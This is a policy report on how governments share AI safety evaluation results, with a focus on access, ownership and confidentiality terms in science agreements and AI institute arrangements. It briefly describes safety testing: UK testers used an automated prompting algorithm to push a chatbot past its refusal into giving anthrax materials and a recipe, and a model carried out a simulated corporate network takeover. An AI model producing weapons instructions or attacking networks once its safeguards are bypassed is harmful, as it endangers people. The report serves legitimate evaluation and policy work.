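# International sharing of AI safety research and evaluation results: access, intellectual property and security terms

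## What is shared, who shares it, and which terms have to be settled

International sharing of AI safety research and evaluation results is the exchange, mostly between governments, of findings about the dangers of advanced AI models and ways to reduce them. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. Governments run many of these tests through AI safety institutes, state-backed bodies that also study the risks of advanced models. The UK announced its institute in November 2023 and now calls it the AI Security Institute. Its US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department.

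Countries that do research together have long written down who may take part, who owns the results and how each side protects its secrets. They often do so in a science and technology agreement between governments, which sets common terms for joint research without obliging either side to do any. The United States and China first signed one in 1979. Arrangements for AI safety so far settle only some of these points.

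### A test in London

In April 2026 the US company Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. The UK institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The institute published its findings six days after the announcement.

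The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In "capture-the-flag" exercises, a model has to break into a target system and retrieve a hidden marker. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The harder test, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network that an attacker can take over in 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole simulation, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute claimed only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had been given access. It could not say whether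 the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

Liz Kendall, the UK technology secretary, said many countries were "extremely interested" in learning from the institute's work, as reported in Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Germany's cyber agency, the BSI, had talked with Anthropic about Mythos but had not been able to test it, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*.

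Suppose the BSI asks British officials for everything behind the published scores: the attack transcripts, the simulated network and the prompts that drew the best performance from the model. The officials would have to settle three sets of terms before they could answer.

Access terms specify who may enter or use which sites, data, materials or models. They might let German staff receive a written summary, read the transcripts in London or take copies home. To rerun the test, the staff would also need Anthropic's permission to use the model.

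Intellectual property terms distinguish background property, which each side owned before the joint work, from foreground property, which the joint work creates. The simulated network is British background property. If German engineers add working defences to it, the improved version is foreground property, and the two governments need to have agreed who owns it, who may use it, and whether either government may license it to a company.

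Security terms govern how the recipient stores the material and who may read it. They protect business-confidential information, meaning commercially valuable, non-public information such as the workings of Anthropic's safeguards. They also cover onward disclosure, the passing of shared information to a third party. Onward disclosure matters when sharing with Germany because it belongs to the European Union, which has its own AI Office. In the June 2026 *UK-Germany joint statement on advanced AI safety and security*, which announced closer work on AI safety, the German minister said that the cooperation reflected Germany's EU membership and the AI Office's powers. A British official sharing attack transcripts with Germany would want to know whether they could be passed to the AI Office.

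Benefit sharing refers to rules or promises on how to divide the gains from shared work or materials. With Anthropic's Mythos model, the main gain was time, since anyone with early access could look for holes in their own software before attackers had anything comparable. Anthropic alone decided how to divide that gain, and its Project Glasswing gave the model first to 12 US technology companies and about 40 other organisations. South Korea's internet security agency joined in June, amid reports of an expansion to some 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to Reuters' *South Korea secures access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI model, Science Ministry says*.

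### What can be shared

The things governments might exchange run roughly from the harmless to the irreversible:

1. Definitions and standards: in July 2026 a ten-member network of AI safety institutes and similar bodies finished its first joint guide to good practice in testing, as reported in the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).
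2. Testing software: governments, companies and academics use Inspect, an open toolkit for running evaluations from the UK's AI Security Institute.
3. Published research: the journal *Science* carried a study by the AI Security Institute of how chatbots persuade people.
4. Evaluation results: CAISI and the AI Security Institute jointly found in July 2026 that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, trails the leading closed US models in cyber capability.
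5. Evaluation data: some test sets hold detailed questions and answers on making weapons, which evaluators cannot safely publish, according to the Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?*.
6. Access to a model: the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 in September 2026, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.
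7. Model weights: the Chinese company DeepSeek lets anyone download the weights of V4-Pro, the numbers that the model learned in training.

The last two items differ widely. RUSI's *Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026) explains that a closed model is reachable only through an interface its owner controls, whereas anyone who has the weights can run, inspect and further train the model. An owner can switch off a tester's account, but nobody can recall weights that someone has copied.

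The order is less firm further up the list because "results" covers very different things. In one exercise that The New York Times watched, UK testers asked a chatbot for instructions for making anthrax. When it refused, they ran an algorithm that sent it thousands of prompts until it produced a list of materials and a recipe. The failure of the safeguards is a result, and the model's developer badly needs to know about it. The algorithm and the recipe are evaluation data, and the recipe would be dangerous in almost anyone's hands. Even the bare result was sensitive enough that the newspaper agreed not to name the model.

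To deal with this, the Canadian institute classifies audiences as well as information. The public gets enough to understand a finding. Trusted bodies, such as governments and designated evaluation networks, may get more sensitive material under controls, and developers may need the full details of a weakness to fix it. Test questions also need protection because, once public, they tend to end up in the training data of later models and inflate those models' scores. The institute wants evaluators to hold back a large proportion of their test sets, though evaluators still disagree about how much.

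Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, identified four kinds of information that carry very little risk: what a country learned in setting up its institute, standards for evaluations, the software to run them, and definitions of an AI incident. They adapted the list from work by Lara Thurnherr, who later published *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) and urged continuous monitoring of the factors behind each decision to share, since those factors change. *Key questions* also lists things institutes might prefer to withhold, including elicitation techniques, meaning the prompting, tools or extra training that draw out the most a model can do. Testers need good elicitation, or their tests will understate the danger, but a rival developer could use the same techniques to get more out of its own models.

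### Who holds what

Companies hold the model weights and the knowledge of how they made the models. The UK institute has no regulatory power, and its researchers receive no information about how the top models are trained, according to The New York Times. They get access to the models under voluntary agreements. CAISI also works under agreements with companies. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models still unreleased, and developers frequently gave it versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The same agreements support testing in classified settings. A foreign government that wanted to see results from classified testing might therefore need permission from both the company and the US security authorities.

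Institutes hold the tests, the recorded outputs and the findings, and they have their own secrets to protect. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that model owners and outside evaluators need protection from each other, and that current methods protect evaluators less well. Anyone who runs a secret test on a company's servers may be revealing the questions to the company.

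Much of the research happens outside both, in universities and non-profit groups. Governments fund a good deal of it. The Alignment Project, through which the AI Security Institute and its partners fund outside researchers, had reached £27 million by February 2026. The Canadian AI Safety Institute funds Canadian and foreign experts through the research organisation CIFAR. This research is the easiest to share because academics already want to publish.

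So a government can often promise its partners only what a company lets it share. Promising more may backfire. Adan and her co-authors warned that companies may be less willing to sign voluntary testing agreements if they know the results will be passed to other governments, which would leave an institute with fewer results to share. The UK-German statement stays within this limit. It commits the two governments to sharing best practice on evaluation, which they control, and doesn't mention test results.

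A company's home government can also intervene. In August 2026 Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the UK institute, described its partnership with the US government as "very robust" in CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*. On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute, whose director told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access. Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British until US authorities had tested them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph, reported that the administration had dropped the request by 11 October.

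The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed in October that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He added that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

The European Union is the main exception to these voluntary arrangements, at least on paper. In May 2026, Commission officials were still planning to visit Anthropic in San Francisco to ask for access to Mythos, according to Bloomberg Law's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). But the AI Office's enforcement powers were due to begin in August, and a Commission spokesperson said it would then ensure access if needed, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. ENISA had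 access to Mythos 5 by September. It is unclear whether the new powers contributed, since the South Korean agency had gained access three months earlier by joining the company's own programme.

### The Network

Institutes exchange findings through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network). At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, a group of governments agreed to create it under the name International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and it first met in San Francisco that November. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

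China is not a member of the Network, but it has set up its own institute since the Network began and has discussed AI risks separately with the United States. Germany, Brazil and Israel have also founded institutes since then. In July 2026 the Network still had the same ten members, and Germany took part only through the EU.

After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the Network's members dropped "safety" from its name and the UK became coordinator (UK government, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*). The new name fits the work, since members exchange methods, have run a few joint tests, and write guidance. The Network had no formal procedure for making decisions at first, and Adan and her co-authors thought it was better seen as a gathering than as an organisation. Members also pursue national aims there. NIST (2026) announced in February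 that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network.

That same month the members published eight points of agreement, including that others should in principle be able to repeat an evaluation. In the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, they listed as an open question what information evaluators should share and what they should withhold.

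### Four positions

Supporters of wide sharing would publish safety findings by default, since the risks cross borders and outsiders can catch mistakes only in work they can see. Others would share in tiers, opening standards and software to everyone but giving sensitive results and data only to partners who can protect them. Under a narrower proposal, rivals, chiefly the United States and China, would exchange only what makes both safer. Bradley gives the hypothetical example of a warning about a model that could help build a biological weapon. Some would not share even with allies, at least for a time. For instance, a US official wanted American systems secured before partners received new models, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

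## How science and technology agreements set access, ownership and benefit terms

The United States has about 60 science and technology agreements with other governments, and more than 2,000 narrower agreements under them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement* (2024). The agreement with China is the most instructive for AI because the two governments have had to keep revising it as they became rivals. Jimmy Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed it in January 1979. The two governments agreed on a new intellectual property annex in 2018. In December 2024 they narrowed the whole agreement and extended it for five years, and the State Department published the revised text in April 2025.

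### A short agreement with many others beneath it

The original 1979 US-China agreement has eleven articles, which the USC US-China Institute's *U.S.-China Agreement on Scientific and Technological Exchange, Jan. 31, 1979* reproduces in full. It names seven fields of cooperation, including agriculture, energy, space and health, and allows the two sides to add more. It also lists permitted activities, such as exchanging scientists and running joint projects, and makes all joint work subject to available funding. Article 5 leaves procedures, costs and the treatment of intellectual property to implementing arrangements, which are narrower agreements that cover a particular field or project.

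The text contains little detail, partly because China wanted it that way. DeMarco (2024), in *From Collaboration to Controversy*, reconstructs the negotiations from diplomatic cables and other archives. On 1 January 1979, China sent the United States a draft that closely resembled its recent agreements with France and West Germany. The Americans replied two days later with the list of fields and some wording on intellectual property. Chinese negotiators resisted that wording because it had no basis in Chinese law at the time. They also wanted their agreements with different countries to match. That left little room to bargain over the main text, so the substantive negotiations took place over the subsidiary agreements.

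By December 2024 there were about 30 protocols between American and Chinese agencies and 40 other sub-agreements. NOAA, the US ocean and weather agency, had two protocols, one on atmospheric science and one on the sea and fisheries. The Clean Energy Research Center, a ten-year programme that began in 2009, had more than 1,000 participants from American universities, national laboratories and companies. It had its own intellectual property annex, and its research teams wrote more detailed plans. For example, the American and Chinese leaders of its water and energy consortium signed a "Technology Management Plan" in July 2016 on how members could exploit intellectual property, according to the US Department of Energy. To find out who owned a result, a scientist in that consortium had to read the plan, the centre's annex and the agreement between the two governments.

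### Access

Under Article 7, each government must use its "best efforts" to get the other side's people and equipment in and out of the country promptly and to provide access to relevant places, institutions, data and materials. This duty requires effort but does not guarantee a result. If a Chinese ministry asks a provincial government to let an American team visit a research station, and the province refuses, the ministry has probably met its obligation. The duty applies only to joint activities under the agreement, so scientists cannot rely on it for projects outside it.

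This clause dates from 1979, and the 2024 text keeps it almost word for word, although CSIS's *The U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement Is Not Yet Obsolete*, an essay by two China specialists, presents it as one of the changes Washington obtained. Under the next article, which is new, neither side "should arbitrarily detain, harass, abuse, or coercively threaten or intimidate" anyone in connection with joint work, or bar them from leaving the country.

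This clause is weaker than it sounds. "Should" usually expresses an intention, whereas Article 7 uses the binding "shall". "Arbitrarily" weakens the clause further, since a government that detains a foreign scientist will normally cite some law. According to CSIS, the American side wanted the new protections because it was worried about scholars doing fieldwork in China. Yet the same revision limited the agreement to work between governments, so the clause would not protect a university geologist on a private research trip.

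The 2024 revision also added an annex on data transparency and reciprocity, which gives government agencies a voluntary way to exchange data. CSIS links the annex to China's 2021 Data Security Law, which made working with Chinese data harder. The annex probably can't override that law, because joint activities remain subject to each country's laws and regulations. A Chinese agency could therefore cite the law as a reason to withhold data, even if its American partner cited the annex.

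Article 7 would do even less for access to AI models. A government can open its own laboratories and archives to visitors, but companies hold the leading models. Under a best-efforts clause, the US government might have to ask Anthropic to admit a foreign tester, but it would not have to make the company agree.

The terms for access to findings are more generous. Article 8 allows the two sides to release information from joint work to scientists everywhere through the usual channels, unless an implementing arrangement provides otherwise. The Congressional Research Service summarises this as a rule that information "is to be made publicly available", but Article 8 permits publication without requiring it. Because publication is allowed by default, a partner that wants secrecy has to negotiate for it in advance.

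### Ownership

The 1979 articles mention intellectual property once, as something that implementing arrangements may cover. The 2018 annex, printed in the US State Department's *Scientific and Technological Cooperation* (2018), runs to about four pages and took more than two years to negotiate. In 2016 the governments extended the agreement for a year to make time for the talks, according to NOAA's catalogue entry for the *Agreement between the Government of the United States of America* (1979). The talks were unfinished when the agreement ended on 26 August 2018, and the governments revived it with a protocol signed that September.

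Each government gets a free, permanent and worldwide licence to translate, copy and distribute the articles, reports and books that come directly from joint work. Copies must name the authors unless an author objects. The licence doesn't mention datasets or computer code.

For other results of joint research, ownership depends on who created them. Each government owns what the people it employs or sponsors create, and the two governments jointly own what their people create together. Unless they agree otherwise, each government may use a result in its own territory and license others there to use it, regardless of who owns it. They must negotiate rights in the rest of the world, taking account of each side's contribution. For example, if American engineers on a joint project invent a battery without Chinese help, the United States owns the invention, but China may license it to manufacturers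 in China.

The inventors' side must also promptly tell the other side about any invention and give it the documents it needs to establish its own rights. Either side can then ask the other in writing to delay publication, normally for up to six months, because publishing too early can ruin the chance of a patent.

The annex also covers results that one country's law protects and the other's does not. For example, British and EU law give the maker of a database a special right in it, and US law has no equivalent. A large collection of test questions for AI models could raise the same problem. If either side believes a project will produce such a result, the two must start talks immediately. If they have not agreed after three months, either can end the project.

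The annex protects business-confidential information if it is identified as such in good time and meets three conditions. The information must give its holder an economic benefit or competitive advantage, it must not be generally known, and its owner must not have released it before without asking for confidentiality. The recipient must protect it in line with the applicable laws, regulations and administrative practices, so the annex adds little where those are weak.

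A description of how Anthropic's safeguards work would easily qualify under this definition. A set of questions about making nerve agents might not, because a government testing body gains no commercial advantage from keeping it secret. The questions need protection because they could help someone kill people, and the annex has no category for information that is sensitive for that reason.

### The clause on licensing rules

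Under the annex, neither country's rules on "inbound technology licensing" may prevent anyone from getting the rights that the annex allocates. These rules govern contracts under which a country's companies or institutes license technology from abroad. The provision applies equally to both countries, but it arose from a dispute over Chinese rules.

*The Revised US-China Science and Technology Agreement* (2025), from China IPR, a blog on Chinese intellectual property law, describes a conflict between the annex and China's regulations on importing technology. Under the regulations, whoever improved imported technology owned the improvement. The foreign supplier was also liable if the Chinese user infringed someone else's rights by using the technology. If an American laboratory brought a water filter to a joint project and Chinese engineers improved it, the annex would let the American side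 use the improved filter at home, but under the regulations the improvement belonged to the Chinese side.

The United States challenged the regulations at the World Trade Organization in March 2018, and China revised them a year later. The annex came in between, so the old regulations stayed in force for about six months after China had promised not to let its licensing rules obstruct the agreed rights. The State Council, China's cabinet, had issued the regulations, so they ranked above an agreement that a ministry had negotiated. In China IPR's view, the ministry could not have resolved the conflict alone.

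The China IPR blog finds a similar weakness in the 2024 text. In English, joint work is subject to each country's "laws and regulations". The Chinese version uses a word for a lower grade of official rule, which might allow a minor body to undo the terms on ownership. This is a lawyer's warning, and the blog gives no instance of a Chinese official trying it. But the mistake is easy to avoid, and anyone drafting an AI agreement in two languages should have a lawyer compare the versions.

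If the two sides disagree about ownership, the institutions involved talk first, and the governments step in if necessary. A dispute goes to binding arbitration only if both governments consent, so a side that expects to lose can refuse. The State Department told the South China Morning Post that the 2024 revision strengthened the dispute provisions.

### A visitor writes some software

The annex has a separate rule for visiting researchers, defined narrowly as people who go to an institution in the other country and do work that the host alone has planned. Before the visit, the host and the visitor's employer may agree who will own what the visitor creates. If they don't, the visitor gets whatever rights, bonuses and royalties the host's policies provide.

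Suppose, for example, that Britain and Germany had adopted the 2018 annex for joint work on AI. An engineer from the BSI, the German cyber agency, spends six months at the AI Security Institute in London. While there, the engineer writes software that adds active defenders to the simulated company network on which British testers tried out Claude Mythos Preview. Nobody discussed ownership beforehand.

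If the institute planned the work by itself, the engineer counts as a visiting researcher and the institute's policies apply. If those policies give the institute whatever people write while working there, the British own the software, and the BSI has paid six months' salary for something it may have no right to run. The BSI's only remaining argument would be that each side may use all results of joint activities in its own country. That right has no exception for visitors, although the ownership rule just before it does. The British could reply that both rules belong to the part of the annex on joint research, and that this work was not joint research. I expect two friendly governments would settle the matter informally, but the text doesn't resolve it.

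If the BSI helped to plan the project, the engineer no longer fits the definition of a visiting researcher, so the rules on joint research apply. Germany, rather than Britain, then owns the software if the engineer wrote it alone, and the two governments own it together if a British colleague wrote part of it. In both cases, each government may use the software in its own country and license it to companies there, but licensing it to a French company would require a deal between them.

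The simulated network remains British background property, and the annex gives nobody else a licence to use it. The engineer could therefore go home with the defenders but no right to use the network they defend. A short letter before the visit could fix this by giving the BSI the right to run the network for its own tests.

If the engineer and the British hosts write a report about the software, both governments may translate, copy and distribute the report, but that licence doesn't cover the code. If the software includes an invention, either government can ask for the six-month delay to publication. If the report draws on details of a company's model that the company has marked as business-confidential, both governments must protect those details. If the report also explains how an attacker could get past the new defenders, the annex gives no ground for withholding that part merely because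 it is dangerous, so the two agencies would need to have dealt with it in their implementing arrangement.

A visiting researcher's home country may have its own disclosure rules. A Chinese regulation from 1986 requires Chinese scholars abroad, in certain circumstances, to tell their embassy about work that might lead to a patent. According to China IPR, neither the 2018 nor the 2024 revision dealt with this requirement. The embassy could therefore learn of an invention early even if the American institute hosting a Chinese researcher has a clear agreement on ownership.

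### What "mutual benefit" requires

Article 1 of the agreement commits the United States and China to cooperate "on the basis of equality, reciprocity and mutual benefit", but the agreement contains no way of measuring benefit and no remedy for a side that gets less. A joint commission, which ordinarily meets once a year, plans and monitors the cooperation but cannot award compensation. In 2023 there were about 124,000 Chinese graduate students in the United States and a reported 469 American students in China, an imbalance that did not breach Article 1.

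The benefits to each country can also differ in kind. DeMarco found that in 1979 American officials hoped to strengthen China against the Soviet Union, sell it technology and gain access to its oil. China wanted to modernise. The United States gained much scientifically only later, as the Reagan administration concluded in 1987. CSIS credits the cooperation with better flu surveillance, which has improved the seasonal vaccine, and with a long study that helped to prevent millions of birth defects. Gains like these need little dividing, because one country can use a medical finding without leaving less for the other.

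According to the Congressional Research Service, US patent officials found in 2017 that China had commercialised over 400 Chinese patents tied to joint projects, with no commercial benefit to the United States. This alone doesn't show a breach of the agreement, because Article 1 gives neither side a share of the other's revenue and the usual ownership rules let each side exploit results at home. To show a breach, the United States would have to find cases in which someone denied it rights granted by the annex or a project plan. Regular reports on patents from joint work would make such cases easier to find, but China IPR points out that the 2024 text doesn't require them.

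Ownership and licensing terms mostly determine how benefits are divided, and the phrase "mutual benefit" has little effect by itself. In Xinhua's *China-U.S. science, technology cooperation meets interests of two peoples, international expectations* (2024), a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson called the essence of China-U.S. cooperation "mutual benefit and win-win", which commits Beijing to nothing in particular. The same words in an AI agreement would not get a partner early access to a model like Mythos unless the agreement also specified who gets access, when, and what they may do with it.

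### What the 2024 revision took out

The US-China science and technology agreement came up for renewal in 2023. The two governments extended it twice by six months, let it lapse in August 2024, and signed a revised version that December. The new version covers only basic research and excludes work related to developing critical and emerging technologies, according to a State Department announcement reported in *US and China Narrow Scope of S&T Cooperation Agreement* (McKenzie, 2024). Those technologies include AI and quantum computing (ABC News, *US updates a science and technology pact with China*). An American official said the two governments could still share data from earthquake sensors, for example (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2024).

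It is unclear how much AI safety work the exclusion covers. Testing whether a finished model can help design a pathogen isn't obviously "developing" a technology, and some safety research is basic research by any ordinary definition. But the elicitation techniques that good testers rely on could also help a developer build a better product. The US government would probably decide the question before any legal dispute arose, because the revision came with closer review of current and future projects by several agencies. China IPR describes this as a requirement to clear technological cooperation in advance. Export controls also apply.

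The revision also limited the agreement to cooperation between governments, which was a bigger change for China than for the United States. According to CSIS, the US government had always thought the agreement governed only its own work, while the Chinese government saw it as support for universities and other bodies too. American science agreements with other countries tend to be narrower than the 1979 text. The 2013 agreement with Thailand, for example, covers major programmes that the governments sponsor or support. DeMarco suggests the agreement with China was broader because the Chinese had supplied the model for it.

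The change could still hurt researchers outside government. China IPR argues that private participants are often more vulnerable than officials when relations are bad, and that it was a mistake to leave them without protection. As a partial remedy, CSIS proposes that universities and scholarly associations publicly declare that they follow the agreement's principles anyway. That might help a university keep a joint project respectable, but it would not oblige either government to protect anyone. Even if AI were not excluded, the limit to governments would be a serious obstacle, because companies hold so much of the knowledge.

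The agreement runs for five-year terms, and either government can end it by declining to renew. The 1979 text has no procedure for leaving early, and the current term runs to August 2029. Under Article 11, implementing arrangements remain valid if the main agreement ends, although the two sides have tied some of them to its term. Rights and obligations under the 2018 annex also survive, so a laboratory keeps its share of an invention.

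John Moolenaar, the Republican who chaired the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, complained that the outgoing Biden administration had constrained its successor. In May 2026, the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) still described the agreement as a "narrower but continuing framework".

### Other ways to write the terms

European agreements leave more of the terms to the researchers. The European Community, the forerunner of today's EU, signed science agreements with China in 1998 and India in 2001. Both go further than a general promise of mutual benefit by providing for reciprocal access to research programmes, so a Chinese or Indian institute can seek a place in a European project and European institutes can seek places in Chinese and Indian ones. For joint research, the partners write a technology management plan that settles ownership, use and publication, much as the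 American and Chinese water researchers did in 2016. Writing the plan takes time at the start of every project, but the partners can base its terms on what they expect to produce, which diplomats negotiating a framework years earlier could not know.

Nuclear regulators have a model that is closer to what AI testers need. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has arrangements with its foreign counterparts for exchanging safety information, much of which comes from private companies. These arrangements usually support "the widest possible dissemination" of that information, subject to national laws and the need to protect proprietary and other confidential material. If the sender marks a document as proprietary, the recipient may share it with other parts of its own government and with contractors who need it for their work, but must get the sender's written consent to share it with anyone else.

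Under a rule like that, if Britain sent Germany the transcripts of an attack by Mythos, German ministries could read them. Germany would need Britain's permission before sharing them with the EU's AI Office, which is not part of the German government.

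## What existing AI safety agreements say about these terms

The main AI safety agreements between governments have no published rule like the one nuclear regulators have. Most are short statements of what two or more institutes intend to do together. The detailed terms on secrecy are in domestic law and in contracts between institutes and companies, and few outsiders have read the contracts.

### London and Washington

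The British technology secretary and the US commerce secretary signed a memorandum on AI safety on 1 April 2024. The UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024) is a short public summary of it. The two countries' AI safety institutes intend to develop a shared approach to testing, carry out at least one joint test, work together on research and explore staff exchanges. They also intend to share information about all their work, as far as "national laws and regulations, and contracts" allow.

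The word "contracts" severely limits this promise, because a company's contract takes precedence over the memorandum. If Google let CAISI test an unreleased model on condition that the results stay inside the US government, the memorandum would give the UK no claim to them. If the contract allowed CAISI to share the results with the UK, the memorandum would support that.

The only access commitment in the summary is a joint test of a "publicly accessible" model, which both institutes could use anyway. The AI Security Institute's website describes the same agreement as one to "share model access". That phrase is not in the summary or the minister's statement to Parliament (UK Parliament, *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research*, 2024), but it may come from the full memorandum. Even so, an institute that uses a model through an account from Anthropic would normally need Anthropic's permission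 before giving a foreign government access.

The summary doesn't cover who owns a test the two institutes build together, or whether Britain may pass American findings to Canada or Germany. Britain and the United States also have a general science and technology agreement, signed in 2017, which might fill some of these gaps. The summary doesn't mention that agreement, so a lawyer would first have to establish that it covers the institutes' work.

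### The Network's "as appropriate"

The Network's founding documents contain weaker commitments. According to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), the Seoul statement behind the Network defined no specific goals or mechanisms. Under the statement, cooperation "may include" sharing relevant information and exchanging or jointly developing evaluations. Members adopted a mission statement in San Francisco in November 2024, in which they planned to share results from their domestic evaluations "as appropriate".

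Each member decides for itself what is appropriate. Members have not promised to share findings or to protect those they receive. This has probably done little harm so far, because the members mostly exchange methods, which need little protection. But if Singapore, for example, wanted to send the other nine members a test containing questions about making nerve agents, it would have to either negotiate secrecy terms with each of them first or trust nine different sets of national rules.

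### The technology deals

In 2025 the Trump administration put much of its scientific cooperation with allies into "technology prosperity deals". The US and British governments signed theirs at Chequers on 18 September 2025, and the White House published the text as *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America*. It covers AI, nuclear power, fusion and quantum technology. Under the deal, CAISI and the AI Security Institute are to work towards best practices in measurement and standards, improve understanding of the most capable models, and exchange staff.

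This deal is the closest successor to the 2024 memorandum, although it does not replace it. It has no equivalent of the memorandum's promise that the institutes would share information across all their work, and no clause on who owns results or how to protect them. It creates no legal obligations and commits no money. If the two governments can't agree on an end date, either can leave on 180 days' notice.

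The deal also depends on trade, because it takes effect "alongside substantive progress" on a separate economic agreement. The United States suspended the deal in December 2025. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, said Britain had to make substantial progress in trade talks first, according to TRT World's *UK seeks swift talks after US pauses tech cooperation deal* (2025). British rules on food were among the things that frustrated American officials.

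Work under the US-UK tech deal restarted tentatively in February 2026, mainly on nuclear projects, according to a Financial Times report relayed in CNA's *US-UK tech deal cautiously restarts with focus on nuclear projects, FT reports*. The AI and quantum parts were not moving, according to the same report as relayed by the Russian state agency RIA Novosti in *СМИ* (2026). CAISI and the AI Security Institute still published joint findings on the Chinese model Kimi K3 that July, so they evidently did not need the deal to work together.

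The Japanese deal has gone more smoothly. The Cabinet Office of Japan's *Memorandum of Cooperation Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal* (2025) took effect when both governments signed it in Tokyo on 28 October 2025, with no condition about trade. It "refocuses" the partnership between the two countries' institutes on promoting AI innovation, through shared work on measurement, industry standards and understanding advanced models. By March 2026 the two governments were cooperating on biotechnology and drug supply chains under the deal, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strengthens U.S.-Japan Alliance* (2026).

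Like the British text, the Japanese one is non-binding and has no clause on confidentiality or ownership of results. But its preamble refers to an existing science and technology agreement between the two countries, and the text leaves existing agreements unchanged. If CAISI and the Japanese institute wanted firm terms for a joint project, they could try to bring it under that older agreement instead of drafting new ones.

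South Korea signed a similar deal in the same week. Digital Watch's *Alliance science pact lifts US–Korea cooperation on AI, quantum, 6G, and space* describes it as a non-binding roadmap that links the two institutes through joint work on measurement and standards. In February 2026 the Korean science minister and Kratsios agreed to set up a working group to carry out the deal (Asia Business Daily, 2026).

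Britain and Canada have gone a little further on security. In October 2026 they renewed a 2024 partnership and said they would improve information-sharing, using "appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting", according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership* (2026). The Five Eyes are an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Its members have long handled one another's secrets, so using its channels saves AI institutes from writing their own rules for storage and clearance. But those channels exclude Japan, South Korea, France, Singapore, Kenya and the EU, which make up more than half the Network.

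The published terms of these arrangements compare as follows:

| Arrangement | Access to models | Ownership of results | Confidentiality and onward disclosure | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK-US memorandum, 2024 (summary) | Joint test of a public model | No published term | Sharing subject to law and contracts; no published rule on onward disclosure | Statement of intentions |
| The Network, 2024 | No promise | No term | Sharing "as appropriate" | Statement of intentions |
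| US-UK technology deal, 2025 | No promise | No term | No term | Non-binding; tied to trade talks |
| US-Japan technology deal, 2025 | No promise | No term | No term | Non-binding; in effect from signature |
| UK-Canada partnership, 2026 | Will explore coordinated evaluations | No published term | Five Eyes channels for sensitive reports | Policy announcement |

### What the companies have signed

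OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements with the US institute, now CAISI, in August 2024. CAISI has since renegotiated those agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, and in May 2026 it signed new ones with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. CAISI's press release announcing the new agreements did not include their text.

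NIST explained that evaluators from other agencies may take part in the tests and that they regularly give feedback through a task force of national security specialists. A company that lets CAISI test its model should therefore expect officials outside the Commerce Department to learn about the model. The release does not mention foreign governments, who owns the test transcripts, or how long the transcripts stay confidential.

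US law gives more detail on one kind of contract, the cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), which federal laboratories use for joint research with companies and other outside bodies. CAISI signed one with OpenMined, a non-profit that writes software for secure computation between organisations, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026). NIST calls its contracts with the big developers simply "agreements", so the same rules may not apply to them. The statute is still a useful guide to what a US laboratory can offer a company.

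Under the statute, a company may keep title to anything its own employees invent during the joint work. In return, it normally gives the US government a free and permanent licence to use the invention. If a government scientist made or helped make the invention, the laboratory must offer the company an exclusive licence for a field of use they agreed in advance. The government again keeps a free licence.

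The government cannot transfer its licence. If a CAISI engineer and an engineer at an AI company invent a better way to detect hidden instructions in a model's input, CAISI can use the method, and the company can take the exclusive commercial rights in the agreed field. The AI Security Institute in London gets no automatic rights to it and would probably have to ask the company for a licence. Under the 2018 US-China annex, by contrast, each government may use the results of joint research in its own country, regardless of who owns them. An American laboratory that promised a foreign partner such rights in work it also did with a company might be promising the same rights twice.

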